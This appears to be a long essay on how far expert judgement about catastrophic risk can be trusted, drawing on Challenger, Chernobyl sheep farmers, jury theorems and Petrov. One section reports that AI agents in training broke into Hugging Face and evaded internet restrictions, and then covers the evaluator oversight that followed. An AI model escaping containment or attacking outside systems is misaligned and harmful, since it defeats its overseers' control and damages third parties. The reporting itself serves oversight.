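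Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned his managers in July 1985 that the seals could fail and cost lives. In a conference call with NASA the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal, and the forecast was far below the 53°F (12°C) of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, told their vice-president for engineering to think like a manager, and then recommended launching.

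Boisjoly was right, but he and his colleagues made a weaker case than the available data allowed. Their discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with damaged seals, one of which was in warm weather, so the pattern looked unclear. The commission later compared all 24 earlier flights and found seal damage on all four of the coldest but only three of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. NASA and Thiokol had the data they needed, but nobody had put them together, and the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

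By then both organisations had grown used to damaged seals. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designers had expected no erosion, so the damage was a sign that they did not understand the seal.

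Feynman found the same gradual loosening in the rules for the main engines. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA intended to use an engine. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

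The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers see something they did not expect from the design. They analyse it, decide that the risk is acceptable and record the decision through the proper channels. The next flight succeeds, so everyone comes to expect the anomaly. At the next review, a slightly worse anomaly looks like a small step from normal rather than a large step from the original design.

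Feynman thought that managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Vaughan's explanation is more troubling because it doesn't depend on bad managers. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted earlier erosion. Every complex machine has anomalies, and an agency that stopped for all of them would never fly. But NASA could have applied Feynman's test and asked whether it understood an anomaly before accepting it.

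After the accident, NASA stopped flying for more than two years and changed its procedures. It then flew for nearly 15 years without losing another shuttle, according to Big Think. This was weak evidence of improvement, because even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of completing more than 80 flights in a row would have been above 40%. In 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

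### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The failed joint was a single part that people had worried about beforehand. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, was more interested in accidents that nobody could have foreseen. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that two features make serious accidents inevitable in some technologies. One is interactive complexity, in which small faults combine in ways that operators can't anticipate. The other is tight coupling, in which events follow one another too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening.

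In Perrow's view, better management can't easily cope with a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures set in advance, and an organisation can't fully have both. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

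Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. They watched aircraft carrier crews, air traffic controllers and the staff of a nuclear power plant, and called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, rank matters less when operations speed up, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing if he sees a problem. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor admitted losing a tool on deck, where an engine might suck it in. The officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere, searched the deck, and praised him in front of the crew the next day.

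These good habits bear directly on premise (4) because they show institutions rewarding people for admitting doubt. But carrier crews rehearse the same operations thousands of times, and what they know was learned through heavy losses by earlier crews. US naval aviation lost 776 aircraft in 1954 alone. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations that already had good records, so they couldn't tell how many others had the same habits and failed.

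Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, although the lack of any accidental nuclear explosion had seemed to be strong evidence for high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, an airfield in Wisconsin received the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters instead, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, but the theory is hard to refute because its supporters can always say that a safe organisation has not yet had its accident.

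### AI developers in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both learned in 2026 that their safety staff had misjudged how well they had contained AI agents during tests. Agents carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. The staff were specialists judging their own companies' systems, and the question was about the present rather than the distant future. The damage was limited, so the companies had a chance to learn from their mistakes, as NASA had with its eroded seals.

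OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September another agent got round its internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI said it would halt training and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Pausing sets a company back against its competitors, so it is better evidence of changed priorities than a promise is. Still, the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and they decide for themselves when to start again. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer those claims at trial.

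Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Earlier, in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought too small and too poorly framed to show much about the overall risk.

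Until recently, outside groups usually tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

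On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators control what they publish, do no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them disagree in public.

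Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove confidential details. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing the details.

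On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under this arrangement, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, but outsiders have to take a lot of the support for them on trust, much like the ministry that must rely on an expert's standing because it can't check her performance.

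OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused.

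In both cases the developer chooses its own evaluator, who may hope to be invited back. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, because it criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and still received the deepest access of any evaluator in October. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened a major release.

The US government has asked for more checks without requiring them. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by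 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Without legal force, the accord carries no penalty for a company that misses these dates or hires an undemanding auditor, though the company risks embarrassment.

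## Judgement by ordinary citizens

The White House accord gives roles to companies, auditors and officials, but none to the public. People who want to involve ordinary citizens in such decisions usually argue either that citizens know things experts miss, or that citizens have a right to decide which risks they bear. A good forecasting record could show that citizens judge danger well, but not that they have a right to decide, which people can have without judging well. Only the claim about knowledge supports premise (5), that somebody else would judge better than experts.

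### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The best-known evidence that citizens know things experts miss comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne's interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, described in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the Cumbrian hills, where sheep ate it with the grass. Scientists first told the farmers the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, and scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. In July the government extended it indefinitely.

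Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. Lambs excrete caesium quickly and lose about half of it every 12 days. Samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the legal limit was 1,000. A lamb at that level should have met the limit in about a week:

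1,500 × 0.5^(7/12) ≈ 1,000

The calculation is correct for a lamb that has stopped eating caesium. Scientists had studied lowland clay soils, which lock caesium up before it reaches new grass, and they assumed the hill soil would do the same. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating it.

The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* put the number of affected British farms at around 9,800, with more than four million sheep. Most were free of restrictions within a few years, but The Independent reported that 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria were still restricted 26 years after the accident. The last controls ended in June 2012, after the agency calculated that people who ate a lot of this lamb would receive at most about a fifth of the yearly radiation limit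 for the public.

The farmers knew things that the scientists had missed. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farms have so little of this grass that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". To test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite would keep caesium out of the sheep, scientists fenced the animals into small plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

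But the three-week forecast missed a fact about soil chemistry that some ecologists claimed to have known. They told Wynne that they had warned the government at the time and that the physical scientists who dominated its advisory system had ignored them. Better-chosen experts could therefore have corrected the forecast, but only the farmers could have said what the official advice would do to a farm.

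The farmers were also right to doubt the scientists' certainty. Many suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes clearly pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. One farmer watched an official measure a large flock and find 13 or 14 sheep above the limit, then retest them and reduce the number to three.

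### Expertise without certificates

Wynne's study is often cited as proof of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, reject the phrase as a contradiction, because a layperson is by definition not an expert. In their view, the farmers were a small specialist group of experts without certificates, and someone who had never kept sheep would have had nothing to add. By the same reasoning, a scientist speaking outside her specialism has no more technical authority than any other citizen.

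Collins and Evans distinguish two ways of taking part in a decision. People with relevant experience, qualified or not, should help answer the technical questions. Everyone else takes part as a citizen or as someone with a stake in the result. Experts who can't easily talk to one another may need a go-between who understands both sides. American AIDS activists did this job themselves by learning enough medical science to argue with researchers about how to run drug trials.

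This explains the Cumbrian case better than a general faith in ordinary people does, but Collins and Evans may still credit the farmers with too much knowledge. They say the farmers had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland because Sellafield had been there for decades. But according to Wynne, hardly anyone had measured radioactivity on the high hills before 1986, so the farmers had received almost no feedback on caesium, despite a lifetime of feedback on grazing.

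It is hard to say who the equivalent of the farmers would be for an unprecedented technology. Nurses can notice when an AI system gives bad advice about their patients, and their objections deserve the same weight as the farmers' warning about fences. But nobody has comparable experience of living with a system more capable than people.

### What a majority can know

Even if no single citizen knows much, a large group might. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of *n* voters has the same chance *p* of choosing it. If *n* is odd and the voters' errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

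P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every *k* from (n + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. As the group grows, its chance of being right rises toward certainty if *p* is above one half and falls toward zero if *p* is below one half.

| Number of voters | Each is right 55% of the time | Each is right 45% of the time |
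|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

A small difference between individuals therefore becomes a much larger difference between crowds. Nobody can tell which column describes the public on a question such as whether people could control a superhuman AI, because there are no earlier answers to check. The public scored poorly in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is not encouraging.

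Independence is even harder to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because they may all have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose that news coverage of a technology is sound 60% of the time, in which case each voter has a 75% chance of being right. The other 40% of the time it is misleading, and each voter has only a 25% chance. On average each voter is still right 55% of the time:

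(0.6 × 75%) + (0.4 × 25%) = 55%

But a majority of 101 voters will now almost always be right when the coverage is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. It will be right about 60% of the time instead of 84%. Adding a million voters wouldn't help, so citizens can't escape the problem by outnumbering experts. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence of this kind is normal in courtrooms and common in expert panels, so experts have the same problem.

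### Diversity and ability

Another argument for including citizens is that people who think differently from one another can solve problems that people who think alike can't. Lu Hong and Scott Page made this argument in 2004 with a computer simulation. In the simulation, 2,000 positions are arranged in a circle, each with a random height, and simple programs search for the highest. Each program has three step lengths between 1 and 20. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new position is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads higher. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped.

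Hong and Page found that ten programs picked at random from the 6,840 possible programs of this kind did better as a group than the ten that scored best individually. They attributed this to the best programs resembling one another and getting stuck in the same places. They also proved a theorem, which Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed what it means. When she chose the programs in a group to be as different from one another as possible, the group did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. She also thought the theorem almost trivial. It assumes that every program sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, but that some other program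 can always move on from there. It then compares a group containing every program with a group of copies of the best program, which all get stuck in the same places.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it calls her point about randomness valuable. A valid theorem can still follow easily from its assumptions, so its relevance to governance depends on whether those assumptions are true of people.

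The computer model assumes that each program can measure the quality of any answer it tries, so the group never moves to a worse one. This assumption fits badly where a danger is unprecedented, because citizens discussing how to control a superhuman AI can't measure their answers this way. A varied group may well think of a danger that specialists have missed, but somebody still has to work out whether it is real.

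### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it 20th. The experts put X-rays seventh, and the League's members put them 22nd. There were only 15 experts, including a lawyer, a geographer and an economist, so they can't have been specialists in most of the things they ranked.

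The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The other groups could also estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk included more than deaths. In later work Slovic found that two qualities of a hazard explained much of the public's response. *Dread* covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to those who bear them. *Unfamiliarity* covers dangers that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to appear. The more dread people felt, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate the hazard.

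Ordinary citizens' reactions to risk can mislead them. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, so a country that closes reactors out of dread and burns coal instead will probably have more deaths. But average yearly deaths are a poor guide to a technology that has not yet had its first disaster. For such a technology, it is reasonable to ask how bad the worst outcome could be and how well anyone understands it, and the public already asks similar questions.

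Superhuman AI seems likely to be both dreaded and unfamiliar, yet experts and the public may disagree about it less than they did about nuclear power. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) cites a survey in which 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. This agreement is fragile because the wording of such questions can change the public's answers enormously.

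### The right to decide

The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued for involving citizens because some questions about science are political. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she considered scientists' hopes of creating life in a test tube and producing superior human beings. Science could show whether these things were possible, but whether to use that knowledge was "a political question of the first order", which professional scientists could not settle. She didn't want to leave it to professional politicians either.

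Ever Not Quite's *On Common Sense and Expertise*, an essay that applies Arendt's ideas to AI, discusses what she wrote about space travel in 1963. She took seriously the objection that laypeople's worries come from ignorance and are therefore irrelevant. She answered that scientists are human beings too, and that they set aside part of their understanding when they work in mathematical language. She thought they should join the debate about what their work means for humanity, but as fellow citizens.

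Arendt's argument applies better to choosing ends than to choosing means. Citizens can decide whether they want superhuman AI at all, but whether a particular safeguard would work is still a technical question.

David Estlund gives a more general reason why expertise doesn't give someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient without having any right to impose it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. But he also thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would.

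Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, apply similar concerns to researchers who study existential risk. They argue that the field's most influential work rests on moral views that few people share, including that humanity ought to create vast numbers of happy beings in the distant future. Under Nick Bostrom's original definition, failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Someone who accepts this definition may regard banning a dangerous technology as dangerous too.

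Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and to recruit colleagues with different values. They also want citizens' assemblies to consider policy recommendations and a wider public to approve them, partly because everyone is exposed to the dangers and should have a say. They also expect democratic groups to judge more accurately, and think voters would block extreme measures, such as Bostrom's suggestion that everyone might have to wear cameras and microphones so that the authorities could prevent mass destruction.

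The argument for judgement by ordinary citizens is strongest on values, because experts in probability have no special knowledge of which futures are worth wanting. The claim about the accuracy of citizens' judgement relies partly on Hong and Page, so doubts about their work apply to it too. The United States, Britain and France have kept nuclear weapons through many elections, which weakens the hope that voters will refuse to tolerate catastrophic risks. Voters also can't consent on behalf of everyone at risk. If a vote in one country approves a technology that could kill people everywhere, most of those in danger will have had no say.

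Jason Brennan rejects the idea that everyone has a right to an equal share of political power. *Against Democracy* (2016) asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant without considering the evidence. The defendant could justly complain, even if the jury had followed the proper procedure. Brennan thinks people can make the same complaint about ignorant voters, whose choices affect everyone. He is willing to consider *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. In one version, everyone votes and takes a test of basic political knowledge, and statisticians estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had passed the test.

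Brennan's jury analogy is a good argument against letting uninformed people make dangerous decisions, but it applies to experts too. Someone harmed by an AI system could complain that its designers had no tested knowledge of how to control it. An epistocracy also needs a way to identify knowledgeable people. A test could do this for knowledge of how a parliament works, but not for superhuman AI, because nobody knows the correct answers.

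### Assemblies and polls on AI and biotechnology

Ordinary polls show that the public is more worried about AI than specialists are. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so it had an interest in the result. Respondents to such polls may also spend only a few seconds on each question.

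Organisers of a *citizens' assembly* invite people by lottery and choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. Experts brief the members, who then discuss the subject for several days and write recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers ask a larger sample the same questions before and after the discussion to measure how opinions change. Most people decline such invitations, so even a lottery tends to favour those with spare time and an interest in public affairs.

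Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in Europe. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran a larger exercise for Meta in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like people if users know they are talking to a machine. In 2025 the laboratory organised another forum, on AI agents, with companies including Meta and Microsoft. These exercises dealt mostly with products that companies already sell or plan to sell soon, so they are better evidence of how people want to use AI than of whether they would accept a small chance of extinction.

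Learning more about a technology doesn't always make people more favourable to it. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate on genetically modified crops. Its open meetings attracted committed opponents, so the organisers also set up small groups of people who had not been involved in the issue. As these people learned more, they became more aware of some possible benefits, but their doubts about the risks also hardened.

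The effect on policy has varied. After a Danish panel of ordinary citizens discussed gene technology in 1987, parliament kept genetic work on animals out of a national research programme. In 2004, the British government approved one genetically modified maize for cultivation, subject to conditions, despite the hostility that *GM Nation?* had recorded. The Belgian panel met too late to influence the EU's AI Act, because European negotiators had already agreed on the main text.

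AI companies can adopt public suggestions more quickly, but they choose which ones. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models, but participants could not make it adopt the rest.

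### Who chooses the briefing experts

Citizens in an assembly learn about a technology mostly from the experts who brief them, so whoever chooses those experts has great influence. In a deliberative poll, an advisory committee with opposing views usually checks the briefing material. Danish panels went further by having members spend two weekends preparing, write their own questions and help choose the experts who would answer them. This makes it harder for a sponsor to choose only sympathetic experts, although the panel usually picks from a list the organisers prepared.

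A balanced panel of witnesses is hard to choose when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. If organisers invite one alarmed researcher and one sceptic, participants may assume that the profession is evenly divided. To match the division among researchers, organisers need to know what it is, but survey results vary with the wording and with who responds. Organisers also have to decide whether economists, historians and people who already work with AI systems should count as experts. Even with a fair panel, a sponsor can influence the outcome, for example by asking participants how a company should release a product but not whether it should build it.

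The problem of shared evidence also arises in an assembly. If 101 people hear the same four experts, and all four share a mistaken assumption, the majority will probably share it too. Organisers could give several assemblies different experts and see whether the assemblies reach the same conclusions. Agreement between them would be better evidence than a large majority in one assembly, though all the experts might still have made the same mistake.

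Assemblies depend less on their experts when they discuss how much danger to accept. Organisers could ask participants what chance of catastrophe they would tolerate in return for particular benefits, and whether they would accept it for their children. People handle small probabilities badly, so organisers should put the question in several forms and let participants revise inconsistent answers. The result could sometimes settle a policy even if the experts still disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, the sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% and the worried participants with 20%. Both estimates would exceed a limit of 0.01%, but if citizens would accept 1%, the decision would still depend on which group of experts is right.

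## Individuals who act on their own judgement

Some dangers must be dealt with in minutes, too soon for a citizens' assembly, which takes months to organise. In the heroic response, one person takes responsibility for an outcome that no role assigns to them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this idea "heroic responsibility" in his Harry Potter fan fiction. The LessWrong forum's entry *heroic responsibility* defines it as getting the job done without shifting any of the responsibility to others. In the story, Harry tells Hermione that reporting bullies to a teacher does not end her duty to their victims, because "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault."

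Someone who acts on her own judgement has to be right about the danger, right that the people in charge won't deal with it, and right that her action won't make things worse.

### When institutions leave mistakes in place

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is mostly about whether the people in charge have missed something. In its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he describes a case where outsiders should assume that they haven't. Anyone who finds a mispriced share can get rich by trading on it, which also corrects the price, and traders soon learn whether they were right. An amateur who thinks he can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's share price should therefore doubt himself. Few other institutions reward people so well for finding mistakes. Yudkowsky lists three conditions under which they may leave even an obvious improvement undone:

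1. The people who make the decision would gain little, or would lose, by making it well.
2. Somebody knows the answer but can't convince the decision-makers, who have no way to tell her from all the other people demanding their attention.
3. Everyone would be better off if they all changed together, but nobody gains by changing alone. Young scientists, for example, can't ignore prestigious journals while universities hire on the basis of them.

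His main example is the intravenous food that American hospitals gave to babies with too little working bowel. Its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. In one trial, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a new liver, compared with four of 42 who switched to fish oil. The soybean group consisted of earlier patients rather than babies assigned at random, which makes this evidence weaker than it sounds. Yet for years hospitals could not easily get the fish-oil product, and nobody with the power to change this stood to gain much from doing so. The US regulator approved the product in 2018, the year after the book appeared.

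Yudkowsky wants outsiders to check their explanations against the facts, since a cynic can find something wrong with any institution. Another chapter, *living in an inadequate world*, considers the theory that the babies died because their parents didn't really care. If so, few parents would have tried hard to save them, but some drove for hours every month to fetch the fish oil from Boston. He also advises outsiders to choose between existing experts rather than invent their own answers. He compares this to picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it.

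Critics reply that outsiders overrate their ability to judge which side is right. Yudkowsky quotes one such argument, based on an experiment by the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. People who scored in the bottom half on a test thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, and those in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%, so feeling competent was only weak evidence of being competent.

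Yudkowsky's best-known example gives the critics some support. He was confident that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money because he trusted certain economists who said so. The bank changed course in 2013, and he wrote that the economy then grew by 2.3% after a period of decline. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis, and Barnett could find no clear change in its trend afterwards. Barnett doesn't claim that the bank was wrong to create more money, so Yudkowsky may have picked the right economists, but he misread the result he offered as confirmation. Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, complains that the last third of the book describes advice Yudkowsky gave to people but omits the details readers need to judge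 it.

The three conditions also explain how a mistake could go uncorrected, but they don't show that anyone has made one. An AI company that profits from moving quickly meets the first condition whether or not it has judged the danger correctly, so an outsider needs evidence about the danger itself to tell whether the company is wrong.

### Leo Szilard

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. He patented the idea and assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When he heard in January 1939 that fission had been discovered, he realised that uranium might sustain the reaction. He urged Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris not to publish what they learned about the neutrons that fission releases, in case German physicists used it to build a bomb. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot's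 group published in March and April. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Germany were writing to their government about nuclear energy and explosives.

That summer Szilard helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. As Nielsen notes, the two men explained the physics, but they also told Roosevelt why it mattered that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines and what the American government should do. Officials could ask other physicists to check the science.

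It is hard to say whether Szilard reduced the danger or increased it. In 1939 he reasonably feared that Hitler would be the only leader with an atomic bomb, and he wanted to prevent that. But in 1942 the German army gave up on building one in time for the war, while the American project went on to produce the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Szilard was an expert on chain reactions, but he could only guess how far the Germans had got.

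The letter may also have mattered less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt's committee began with $6,000 for research, and the American effort became large only after a 1941 British report concluded that a bomb was feasible. Without Szilard, the United States would probably still have built the bomb, though perhaps too late to use it against Japan. People disagree about whether such a delay would have been better, since the war might have lasted longer and some later government might have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

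There is a better case that Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy reduced the danger. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was too impure and relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

### Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and he had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar showed nothing, but the missiles would not yet have been in range. His instructions were to report to his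 superiors, and he had no power to launch anything. He told them it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. Investigators eventually attributed the warnings to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Experts disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated.

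The evidence about Arkhipov is less clear. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the crew didn't know. The Americans were also unaware that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov, who was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him.

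Commanders of other submarines in the group doubted Orlov's story. In *Nuclear Folly* (2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy places the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when an American aircraft dropped flares and the captain mistook them for an attack. Accounts also differ on the rules for firing the torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree, so Arkhipov had a veto. The written orders reportedly required permission from Moscow, but some officers remembered an admiral telling them they could use the torpedo if an attack breached the hull.

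Nielsen's statement that each man stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange is therefore stronger than the evidence allows. But the men can deserve the credit they get even if something else might also have prevented a war. If Petrov reporting an attack would have had a 2% chance of causing a war that killed 100 million people, his decision not to report one saved two million lives on average.

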